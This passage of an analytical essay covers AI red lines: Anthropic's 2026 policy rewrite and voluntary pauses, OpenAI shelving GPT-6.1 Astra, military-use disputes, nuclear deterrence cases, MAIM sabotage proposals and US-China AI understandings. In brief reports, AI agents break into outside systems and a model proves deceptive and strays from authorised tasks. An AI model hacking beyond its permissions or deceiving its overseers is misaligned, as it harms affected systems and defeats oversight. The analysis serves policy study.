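Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It said its tests could neither prove nor rule out that a model had reached a threshold, which weakened its case for others to act. It also said that policymakers in Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model's files from the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that burdensome consequences give a developer a reason not to admit that it has reached a threshold.

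Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on its competitors. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that the catastrophic risk is contained, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic cannot match it. If even one close competitor is careless, neither promise applies. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs. In terms of the game, the company used to promise to stop unless its rivals went on, and now promises something close to stopping once they have stopped.

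### What the critics answered

Holden Karnofsky accepted much of the responsibility for the rewrite. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing even if others did not, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

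Critics in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if a company can change a commitment at any time, it hasn't made a commitment. Karnofsky answered that his earlier writing had openly recommended escape clauses, and that he had expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. One critic said other Anthropic staff had told him the policy might change as the company learned more, but had never told him it depended on what rivals did.

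Critics answered the argument about rivals by pointing to regulation. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but say that Anthropic's own logic means it should push harder for regulation that would bind everyone. Max Tegmark blames the companies for the race. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he told Axios that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Karnofsky replied to similar comments that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he had hoped, and that asking for too much can backfire. A commenter objected that political will partly depends on what AI companies tell the public, so Anthropic could help create it by saying that a pause is possible and desirable.

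Williams and Freund set out three choices for a company in Anthropic's position. It could keep the pledge, pause if necessary and fall behind. It could keep the pledge but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much danger its own models added. Or it could drop the pledge and say why, which they think was the best of the three.

A fourth choice would have been to keep the pledge and let an independent evaluator decide when the escape clause applied, based on whether a rival had passed the threshold without equivalent safeguards. That would have addressed the danger of stopping alone, kept stopping as the default, and reduced the temptation to hide a crossing, since the company would no longer be the only judge. The argument about rivals is a good reason to have an escape clause, but Anthropic already had one, so it is a weaker reason to remove the pledge.

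### Calls to slow down together

After Anthropic gave up its promise to stop alone, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, called in June 2026 for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause together, as Quartz (2026) reported. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the proposal depended on effective verification and on well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopping under the same conditions. The United States and China would both have to take part.

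The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* called this a pledge that "never has to be kept", because at least one laboratory will always refuse. The objection is strong if the pledge requires every developer to agree. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by requiring only countries that accounted for two-thirds of consumption to join, and then making it unprofitable for others to stay out.

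*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours. In a stag hunt, this would be useful because it would show each company that the others also wanted to stop. But none of them had said how much their company would slow down or how the others could check, and the White House accord they signed later that month settled neither point.

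Individual companies did pause for their own reasons. By early September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed that they had temporarily halted some advanced training after their AI agents broke into outside systems. Anthropic's halt lasted several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

### The threshold Anthropic met in November

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this announcement with the company's other documents. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count progress it expects from future models as well as progress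 it has seen.

The decision was more cautious than the policy's critics might have predicted, since Anthropic could have waited for clearer evidence. But it required much less of Anthropic than it would have a year earlier. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic expected a model at this level to need security strong enough to stop theft by governments, and a strong written case that the model was not pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had pledged to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

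Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to do the following at the threshold:

- pursue ambitious research on security
- log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats from staff or from AI systems
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by looking inside them
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
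- report on all this, with at least one outside review

The stronger measures, including security against governments, are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic has said it cannot commit to following them alone. It did not have to stop training, delay a release or limit its own use of AI. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead did not seem to apply either, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

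### What Anthropic paused on 30 November

Less than three weeks later Anthropic did hold back, although its policy did not require it to. It took four separate measures, which some news reports described as a single six-week pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the measures "voluntary and unilateral".

| What Anthropic restricted | Until when |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Its classifiers, which detect and block misuse, reach the standard it thinks more capable models need |
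| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | Staff have tested it further and strengthened monitoring and controls |
| The main training run of its next model, planned for November | January at the earliest, and later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Use of each new model that advances the frontier to improve future models | 14 days after training |

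*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the essay on the release pause, which has no fixed end date and covers only new models, so customers keep the ones they already use. Anthropic will decide when the classifiers are good enough. The six-week delay applies to training, and the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 staff from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

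None of these measures depends on what rivals do, so they count against the strongest form of Anthropic's February argument, that a company cannot viably stop alone. A company can evidently stop alone for a while. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

But a delay that is a large sacrifice for a company may barely postpone the danger. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effect of each step. In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if kept up as AI takes over research, would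 postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. The model is uncertain and describes events that have not happened, but its estimates illustrate the game's second problem, that stopping alone may barely reduce the risk.

Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic adopted. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents this gap as a sign of competitive pressure. The game predicts roughly this result, since a company will make the sacrifice it can bear alone and ask for a law to impose the rest on everyone.

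In the essay, Amodei argues that a leading company can also change what its rivals do. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could work for practices that help with recruitment, such as admitting outside evaluators. It is less likely to work for a long pause, since a rival that copied it would give up much more than it could gain in recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race to lead, and so encourages its rivals to race as well. Amodei concedes that this tension is real.

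He still calls a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". This promise is broader than the one the company removed in February, but it has no threshold, test or outside judge.

Legislation could remove most of what an American company would gain by continuing while its American rivals stop. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or release until a developer's safeguards have caught up. Lifland would instead limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research, because he thinks regulators cannot yet reliably judge whether safeguards are good enough. He also thinks a safe slowdown would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so rules for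 American companies alone would not be enough.

### OpenAI, Google and the Pentagon

OpenAI added its own escape clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. These conditions are better than those in Anthropic's second clause, though OpenAI would again judge for itself whether they were met.

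OpenAI did not use the clause in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up an imminent product while its rivals were free to release theirs. However, customers would not have wanted a model that deceived them, so OpenAI's commercial and safety interests partly coincided. It also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

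Google's pledge on weapons lasted much longer. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI in a post explaining the change, and said democracies should lead. By then other AI companies were seeking military work, and Google's staff did not organise on the scale they had in 2018.

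A year later Anthropic kept a similar line under much heavier pressure. Its contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes and set a deadline of 27 February 2026. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said the contract still protected similar limits.

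Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked the president's order and one version of the supply-chain designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version, issued under a different law, while it considered the case. After the two rulings, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies while the litigation continued. Neither ruling finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

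The refusal also brought some benefits. Anthropic's app topped Apple's download chart within days, Atlas Daily reports. By September the company was on good enough terms with the White House to sign its accord.

### Which lines survived competition

Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in the same week that it refused the Pentagon, so its leadership and their sincerity can't explain why it kept one line and dropped the other. One explanation is that the two lines had different purposes. The pledge was meant to reduce the total danger from AI, and a rival that kept going could defeat that purpose. The contract limits were meant to keep Anthropic from taking part in something it thought wrong, and they could do that even if the Pentagon bought the same service from OpenAI. But Google dropped its weapons pledge, which had the same purpose as Anthropic's contract limits.

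The length of the sacrifice, and what rivals could gain during it, fit the cases better.

| Line | How long the drawer had to hold back | What rivals or outsiders could gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | About seven months | Scientific credit | Held until rules replaced it |
| Montreal Protocol | Permanently | Little, because members restricted trade with them | Held |
| OpenAI's standards for GPT-6.1 Astra | Weeks | A short lead | Held |
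| Google's weapons pledge | Permanently | Military contracts | Removed after nearly seven years |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Until safeguards were ready, possibly years | The lead in AI | Removed before it forced a pause |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | As long as the Pentagon insists | Military contracts | Held when tested in February 2026 |

Those who set short-term red lines kept them even though their rivals could gain a little. The Montreal Protocol, which was open-ended, lasted because its members removed most of what a country could gain by staying out. Google and Anthropic removed open-ended promises that left their rivals free to profit. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, especially when those who set the lines choose which ones to declare.

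Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is the exception, an open-ended line that the company kept while a rival took the business. The Pentagon's public demand and deadline made the line easier to keep, because Anthropic could not reword its limits, as it could its scaling policy, without visibly giving in. Military work was also a small part of its sales, and the court order limited the damage to its other business. Google's pledge never faced such a public ultimatum, and the company dropped it after almost seven years.

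## Red lines between states: stakes and assurance

An American AI company that fears its rivals can ask Congress to bind them all. States have no comparable authority to turn to, because any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto action. A state that draws a red line for another state must therefore enforce it alone or with allies, against a target that can often retaliate. Such a line depends mostly on the enforcer caring about the matter at least as much as the target does, and on the target believing that it will be better off if it complies.

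Schelling described a nuclear crisis as a competition in risk-taking, in which neither side wants a war but each can make one more likely. Suppose a state would lose S by backing down and W by fighting. It will stand firm as long as the chance of war is below S/W. If each side would lose 1,000 in a war, an enforcer with a stake of 50 will run a risk of up to 5%, and a target with a stake of 200 will run a risk of up to 20%. A target that knows this can ignore the red line and expect the enforcer to give way first. Relative stakes matter less when the enforcer would lose little by punishing a violation. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a single raid, and Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not strike back.

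Both conditions were in doubt in early 2022, as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border. In *Foreign Affairs* that February, Altman and Powers noted that American officials had avoided saying exactly how much aggression would be too much, but had said clearly that an invasion would bring "massive" economic consequences. Russia invaded within weeks. President Joe Biden had already ruled out sending American soldiers to fight, which showed Moscow how much the United States was willing to risk. President Vladimir Putin had demanded a written guarantee that Ukraine would never join NATO, and the alliance refused. Probably no assurance would have satisfied him, since he had published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people.

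Assurance is especially difficult for a powerful enforcer, because the forces that make its threats believable also give the target reason to fear an attack even if it complies. The United States had this problem with North Korea.

### North Korea's first bomb

In November 1993 President Bill Clinton said that North Korea could not be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb. The following spring, North Korea began unloading fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for several bombs, and the Pentagon planned a strike on the site. American aircraft could have destroyed the buildings easily, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, a city of about 10 million people. American commanders estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first three months.

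The two governments instead made a deal, the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium programme and let inspectors watch the site. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year, two power reactors by about 2003, steps towards normal relations, and a formal assurance that it would not attack with nuclear weapons. The freeze lasted eight years. Without it, North Korea could probably have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs.

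Neither side fully kept the bargain. Oil shipments often ran late, and builders did not pour the concrete for the first reactor until August 2002. North Korea had meanwhile begun secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium. In January 2002 President George W. Bush called it part of an "axis of evil" with Iran and Iraq. That October American officials confronted North Korea over the enrichment. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

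In May 2003 President Bush said that the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea. The United States had invaded Iraq two months earlier, and North Korea's government said the war showed that accepting inspections did not prevent an attack. North Korea extracted the plutonium from its stored fuel rods and declared in February 2005 that it had built nuclear weapons. In early October 2006, after North Korea announced that it would conduct a nuclear test, the American envoy Christopher Hill warned that the country could have a future or these weapons, but not both. North Korea carried out the test on 9 October.

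The Security Council responded with sanctions on heavy weapons and luxury goods. Bush drew a new line on the day of the test, saying he would hold North Korea fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to anyone else. Within months the old line had collapsed, and American negotiators had offered fuel oil again and agreed to resolve a dispute over about $25 million of North Korean money in a Macau bank.

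North Korea's rulers thought the bomb would protect their regime, and perhaps their lives. Washington saw a North Korean bomb as a serious danger, but South Koreans would have suffered most from a war to prevent it, and their government opposed one. China supplied much of North Korea's food and fuel, so it had the most economic power to punish the country, but it had little wish to do so because it feared its neighbour's collapse more than its bomb.

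The assurances were also weak. In September 2005 the United States declared it had no intention of attacking or invading North Korea. The same month, the US Treasury accused the Macau bank of laundering North Korean money, which led the bank's regulators to freeze the accounts. American officials regarded this as law enforcement, but the North Koreans took it as proof of bad faith and left the talks. Better promises might still have failed, because North Korea had worked on enrichment while it was receiving oil. But the plutonium freeze ended when the deal did, and North Korea tested a bomb after the payments and the promises had broken down.

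Later events made assurance even harder. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. In May 2026, almost 20 years after North Korea's first nuclear test, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, reaffirmed their shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, but the White House gave no details (Financial News, 2026).

### Russia's warnings over weapons for Ukraine

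Russia cared more about the war in Ukraine than did the states it was trying to deter, yet most of its warnings failed. On the day of the invasion, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Russian officials then issued warnings about one weapon after another.

| Weapon or permission | Russian warning | When Ukraine's allies went ahead |
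|---|---|---|
| HIMARS rocket launchers | June 2022: Russia would hit new targets if Ukraine received longer-range missiles | June 2022 |
| ATACMS missiles | September 2022: a "red line" that would make the United States a party to the conflict | October 2023 |
| Western battle tanks | January 2023: an extremely dangerous decision | From February 2023 |
| F-16 fighter jets | May 2023: "colossal risks" for the West | Summer 2024 |
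| Western missile strikes deep inside Russia | September 2024: NATO countries would be at war with Russia | November 2024 |

After the last of these steps, Russia loosened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons and fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. As before, Russia punished Ukraine rather than the governments that had ignored its warning.

Putin had staked his rule on the war in Ukraine, whereas most Western voters could lose interest in it. But he had much less at stake in stopping any one weapon from being supplied. To punish the suppliers directly, he would have had to attack members of a stronger alliance with its own nuclear weapons. Western governments made this choice harder by sending shorter-range weapons first, waiting to see how Russia reacted, and then sending more.

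Russia also offered the suppliers almost nothing for holding back. It kept bombing Ukrainian cities no matter which weapons the suppliers withheld, so a government that refused to send tanks could expect only a weaker Ukraine. If Putin had offered, say, to stop attacking power stations in exchange for a limit on missile range, some governments might have accepted.

The warnings had some effect. The Biden administration held back ATACMS for more than a year, partly because it feared escalation. In October 2025 Trump declined to send Tomahawk cruise missiles after Putin warned him against it, though he also said the United States needed its own stock. A much simpler line held throughout the war's first years. NATO governments did not send their armies to fight Russia, and Russia did not bomb the depots in Poland that the weapons passed through. Everyone could recognise a crossing, both sides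 feared what would follow, and each side gained something by staying behind the line.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a red line against a bid for dominant AI. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, before it was finished. The state might start by secretly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none should start such a project. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

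The proposal does well on the first condition, because the enforcer would care as much as the target. If the rival's project succeeded, the rival could dominate everyone else, and if its developers lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. But the proposal also depends on four premises that other writers have attacked: that the project is visible, the line is clear, sabotage works, and the resulting conflict stays limited.

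AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes the premise that states can see each other's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but those counts reveal little about better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less hardware than its American rivals. A government that misreads the evidence may miss a breakthrough, or it may attack a data centre that only runs ordinary services, punishing a target that had complied.

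Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They add that frontier development needs huge, hot data centres that are hard to hide, and that most AI companies guard their secrets badly. This is good reason to think states could detect a rival's project, but less reason to think they could tell how far it has got. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation and still could not say exactly how much Anthropic's research had sped up.

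Critics have also asked where the line is. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear line in a nuclear attack, while AI deterrence has none. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest fully automated AI research, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) considers this much too late, because a state that waits until then may have very little time to respond. AI companies automate their research gradually, so a rival might never find a step that justifies an attack.

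Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months or years. They add that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested it by taking down the American power grid. Governments could begin with a rough line and clarify it in talks. But an unclear response is easier to live with than doubt about whether anything has happened. Everyone would notice a national blackout, while even the company involved may not know when its research became fully automated.

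Sabotage may also do too little damage. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. An AI developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

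This makes the plan demanding. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 1,000 to a state and the project costs 100. If sabotage only stops the project, trying is worthwhile unless the saboteurs are more than 90% likely to succeed. If they would also inflict a punishment of 400 whenever they succeeded, a likelihood of about 64% would be enough to deter the state. Threatening further punishment makes deterrence more effective, but it also makes war more likely.

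Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage might not stop a determined state. They argue that it would still slow the state down by forcing it to spend money on protecting its data centres, and that the state's refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else of its intentions. They want the arrangement to last only for some years, until states can build something more stable. These claims are reasonable, but they describe a way to delay a rival, which falls short of the original proposal's promise that no rival would try.

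The premise that conflict would stay limited is the hardest to defend. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a ladder of escalation, so that a state can show its anger with a small attack and give the other side a chance to stop. It also recommends placing data centres far from cities. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI may make computer systems so secure that covert sabotage stops working. The threat would then be dangerously unstable because it would depend on missiles alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage, including the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States, so these cases don't show what China or the United States would do if the other bombed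 its data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superintelligence would bring these dangers anyway and that their proposals reduce them. That is partly right, since a government that feared for its survival might attack even without a doctrine of sabotage. But a public doctrine would also give each side a reason to prepare attacks and to interpret the other's preparations as the start of an attack.

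### Promising not to attack or dominate

Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, a critic of MAIM, would start with assurance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would support the promise with better intelligence, continued investment so that neither side falls far behind, and above all resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and protecting data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt.

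Hendrycks and his colleagues give the opposite advice on resilience. They want data centres to stay vulnerable, because nobody can stop a protected project. Mazarr replies that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate. The disagreement depends on how suddenly AI could make one country dominant. Mazarr expects many small advances, spread unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which a rival has to act or lose everything. Protecting data centres makes both sides safer if he is right, but if progress is abrupt, it shields the leading country's project until it is finished.

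China would still need a reason to believe that a dominant United States would leave it alone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) assume that the US might gain a large enough advantage in AI to threaten other countries' survival at little risk to itself, and ask how it could show in advance that it would not do so.

Their game has two states. State A expects to gain the advantage and privately knows whether it is aggressive. State B must decide whether to start a preventive war before A gains it. Suppose B would lose 200 from the war and 1,000 from domination by A. B should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. If B thinks A has a 50% chance of gaining the advantage and, having gained it, a 50% chance of using it to dominate, the chance of domination is 25% and B attacks. If assurances lower B's estimate that A would use the advantage to dominate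 to 35%, the chance of domination falls to 17.5% and B waits. A therefore doesn't have to convince B completely. Patell and Guest think that restraint becomes much more feasible when a rival is uncertain about American power and intentions.

Spending money up front does not show that a state is peaceful. An aggressive state has at least as much reason to avoid a preventive war, since it hopes to profit later, so it will pay for the same show of goodwill. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if it is larger than what an aggressive state would gain by domination. Audience costs are unlikely to be that large. American voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have little power over a country that no longer needed them.

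Intentions can also change. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran under a new president and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. A Chinese official considering an American promise would remember this.

Some of the measures Patell and Guest suggest could start soon. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike and could supervise secret weapons programmes more closely. A later government could reverse these measures, but each would create some delay and publicity. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI weapons might lead other countries to believe the United States was close to having them, and so speed up the race.

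A more radical idea is escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. This avoids the question of when to return the deposit, because the United States could use the chips while they were abroad. But a country with superintelligence might be rich enough to abandon the chips or strong enough to take them back, although taking them back would require attacking the host and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest consider such schemes speculative and far outside current policy.

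### When an agreement to limit AI should end

Even a state that trusts its rival may refuse a limit that could bind it forever. AI could bring large economic gains, and a limit that makes sense today may be unnecessary once researchers know how to control stronger systems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how an agreement between NATO members and China to cap training compute could end. It reviews treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them specifies the conditions that would show its purpose had been achieved. Instead, they mostly say how a member can leave early.

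Each possible condition for ending the limit has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could prepare in advance to race as soon as it arrived. Governments could wait for experts to agree that AI had become safe, but they might not trust the experts or might weigh the dangers differently. They could require a period without AI accidents, but somebody who wanted the limit to continue could cause one.

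Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke includes this exit clause mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would otherwise leave it out.

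The exit clause gives each member some assurance that it won't be trapped, but weakens its assurance that the others will stay. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under a similar clause, and Finke notes that many members still do not accept its withdrawal as valid. The United States used another such clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Because the limit would end after five years, members who want to keep it would also have to win agreement to extend it, while one that wants to race could simply wait. Drafters could instead make the limit continue until members agree that the conditions for relaxing it have been met, but fewer governments might then sign.

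### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have made no agreement of this kind. Their most specific shared line on AI dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their joint statement included no inspections or penalties.

Trump and Xi went further on procedure at a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) adds that the two governments agreed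 to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. News of a further understanding came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it on television on 20 November (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He was quoted as saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The public statements that month also mentioned "minimum guardrails" for AI but did not define them. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

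| Date | What the leaders agreed | What it requires them to do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep a human in that decision, with no outside check |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Hold the next meeting by November and set up the channel, with no stated duty to report any particular incident |
| November 2026 | People should be involved in military decisions, and AI should not carry out major actions alone | Unclear, because neither side has defined "involved" or "major" |

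The nuclear line is probably the most dependable, although nobody can enforce it. Neither president has much to gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war, and American policy already required a human in that decision. In the compliance model, B is close to zero or even negative, so it takes little threat to keep a state from crossing the line.

The November line covers actions that armed forces have stronger reasons to automate. A drone that chooses its own target can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link, and a missile defence system may have only seconds to react. Bessent's first formulation requires a person to take part in every military decision, but his second rules out autonomy only for major actions, so it would not cover many drone strikes. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each attack, or only that an officer switched the system on. Neither government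 could check the other's practice without seeing some of its most secret software.

None of these understandings limits how capable an AI system either country may build, and none includes a promise not to sabotage the other's projects or use AI to dominate it. China also gets little relief from American restrictions in return for cooperating. Udinmwen notes that Washington was strengthening its ban on Chinese companies around the same time. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the restrictions will continue however carefully it behaves.

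The incident channel may be more useful than the declarations. In 2026, AI models being tested at American companies broke into real outside systems. If such a model entered a Chinese military network, China might mistake the intrusion for an attack. A prompt and believable explanation could keep China from retaliating against the United States for an unintended intrusion. China would be more likely to believe the explanation if the two governments had already agreed which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what evidence they must share.

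## Six proposed AI red lines measured against the properties

The United States and China have agreed on little beyond nuclear weapons and a channel for incidents, but scientists, campaigners and UN officials have asked governments for much more. Their proposals vary in how specific they are, and few include a consequence for crossing a red line.

### What the proposals ask for

At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced the earliest of the main lists. In addition to the line on self-replication, its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI systems should not seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses. It also says that no system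 should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines. This last rule protects the others, because a test proves little if the model can fake the result.

The scientists also outlined how to enforce their lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or ability, and a country would get access to world markets only if an international audit approved its rules. The Montreal Protocol similarly limited trade with countries that had not joined it.

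Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign offers examples of red lines but doesn't endorse a specific list. It proposes a treaty with clear prohibitions, checks that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee them.

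Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026 and will almost certainly miss the deadline. The campaign itself planned only to start negotiations by the end of the year, through a UN General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers.

On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for red lines and independent verification. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he addressed the call to countries in AI companies' supply chains as well as those where the companies are based. A week later, in an open letter, he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

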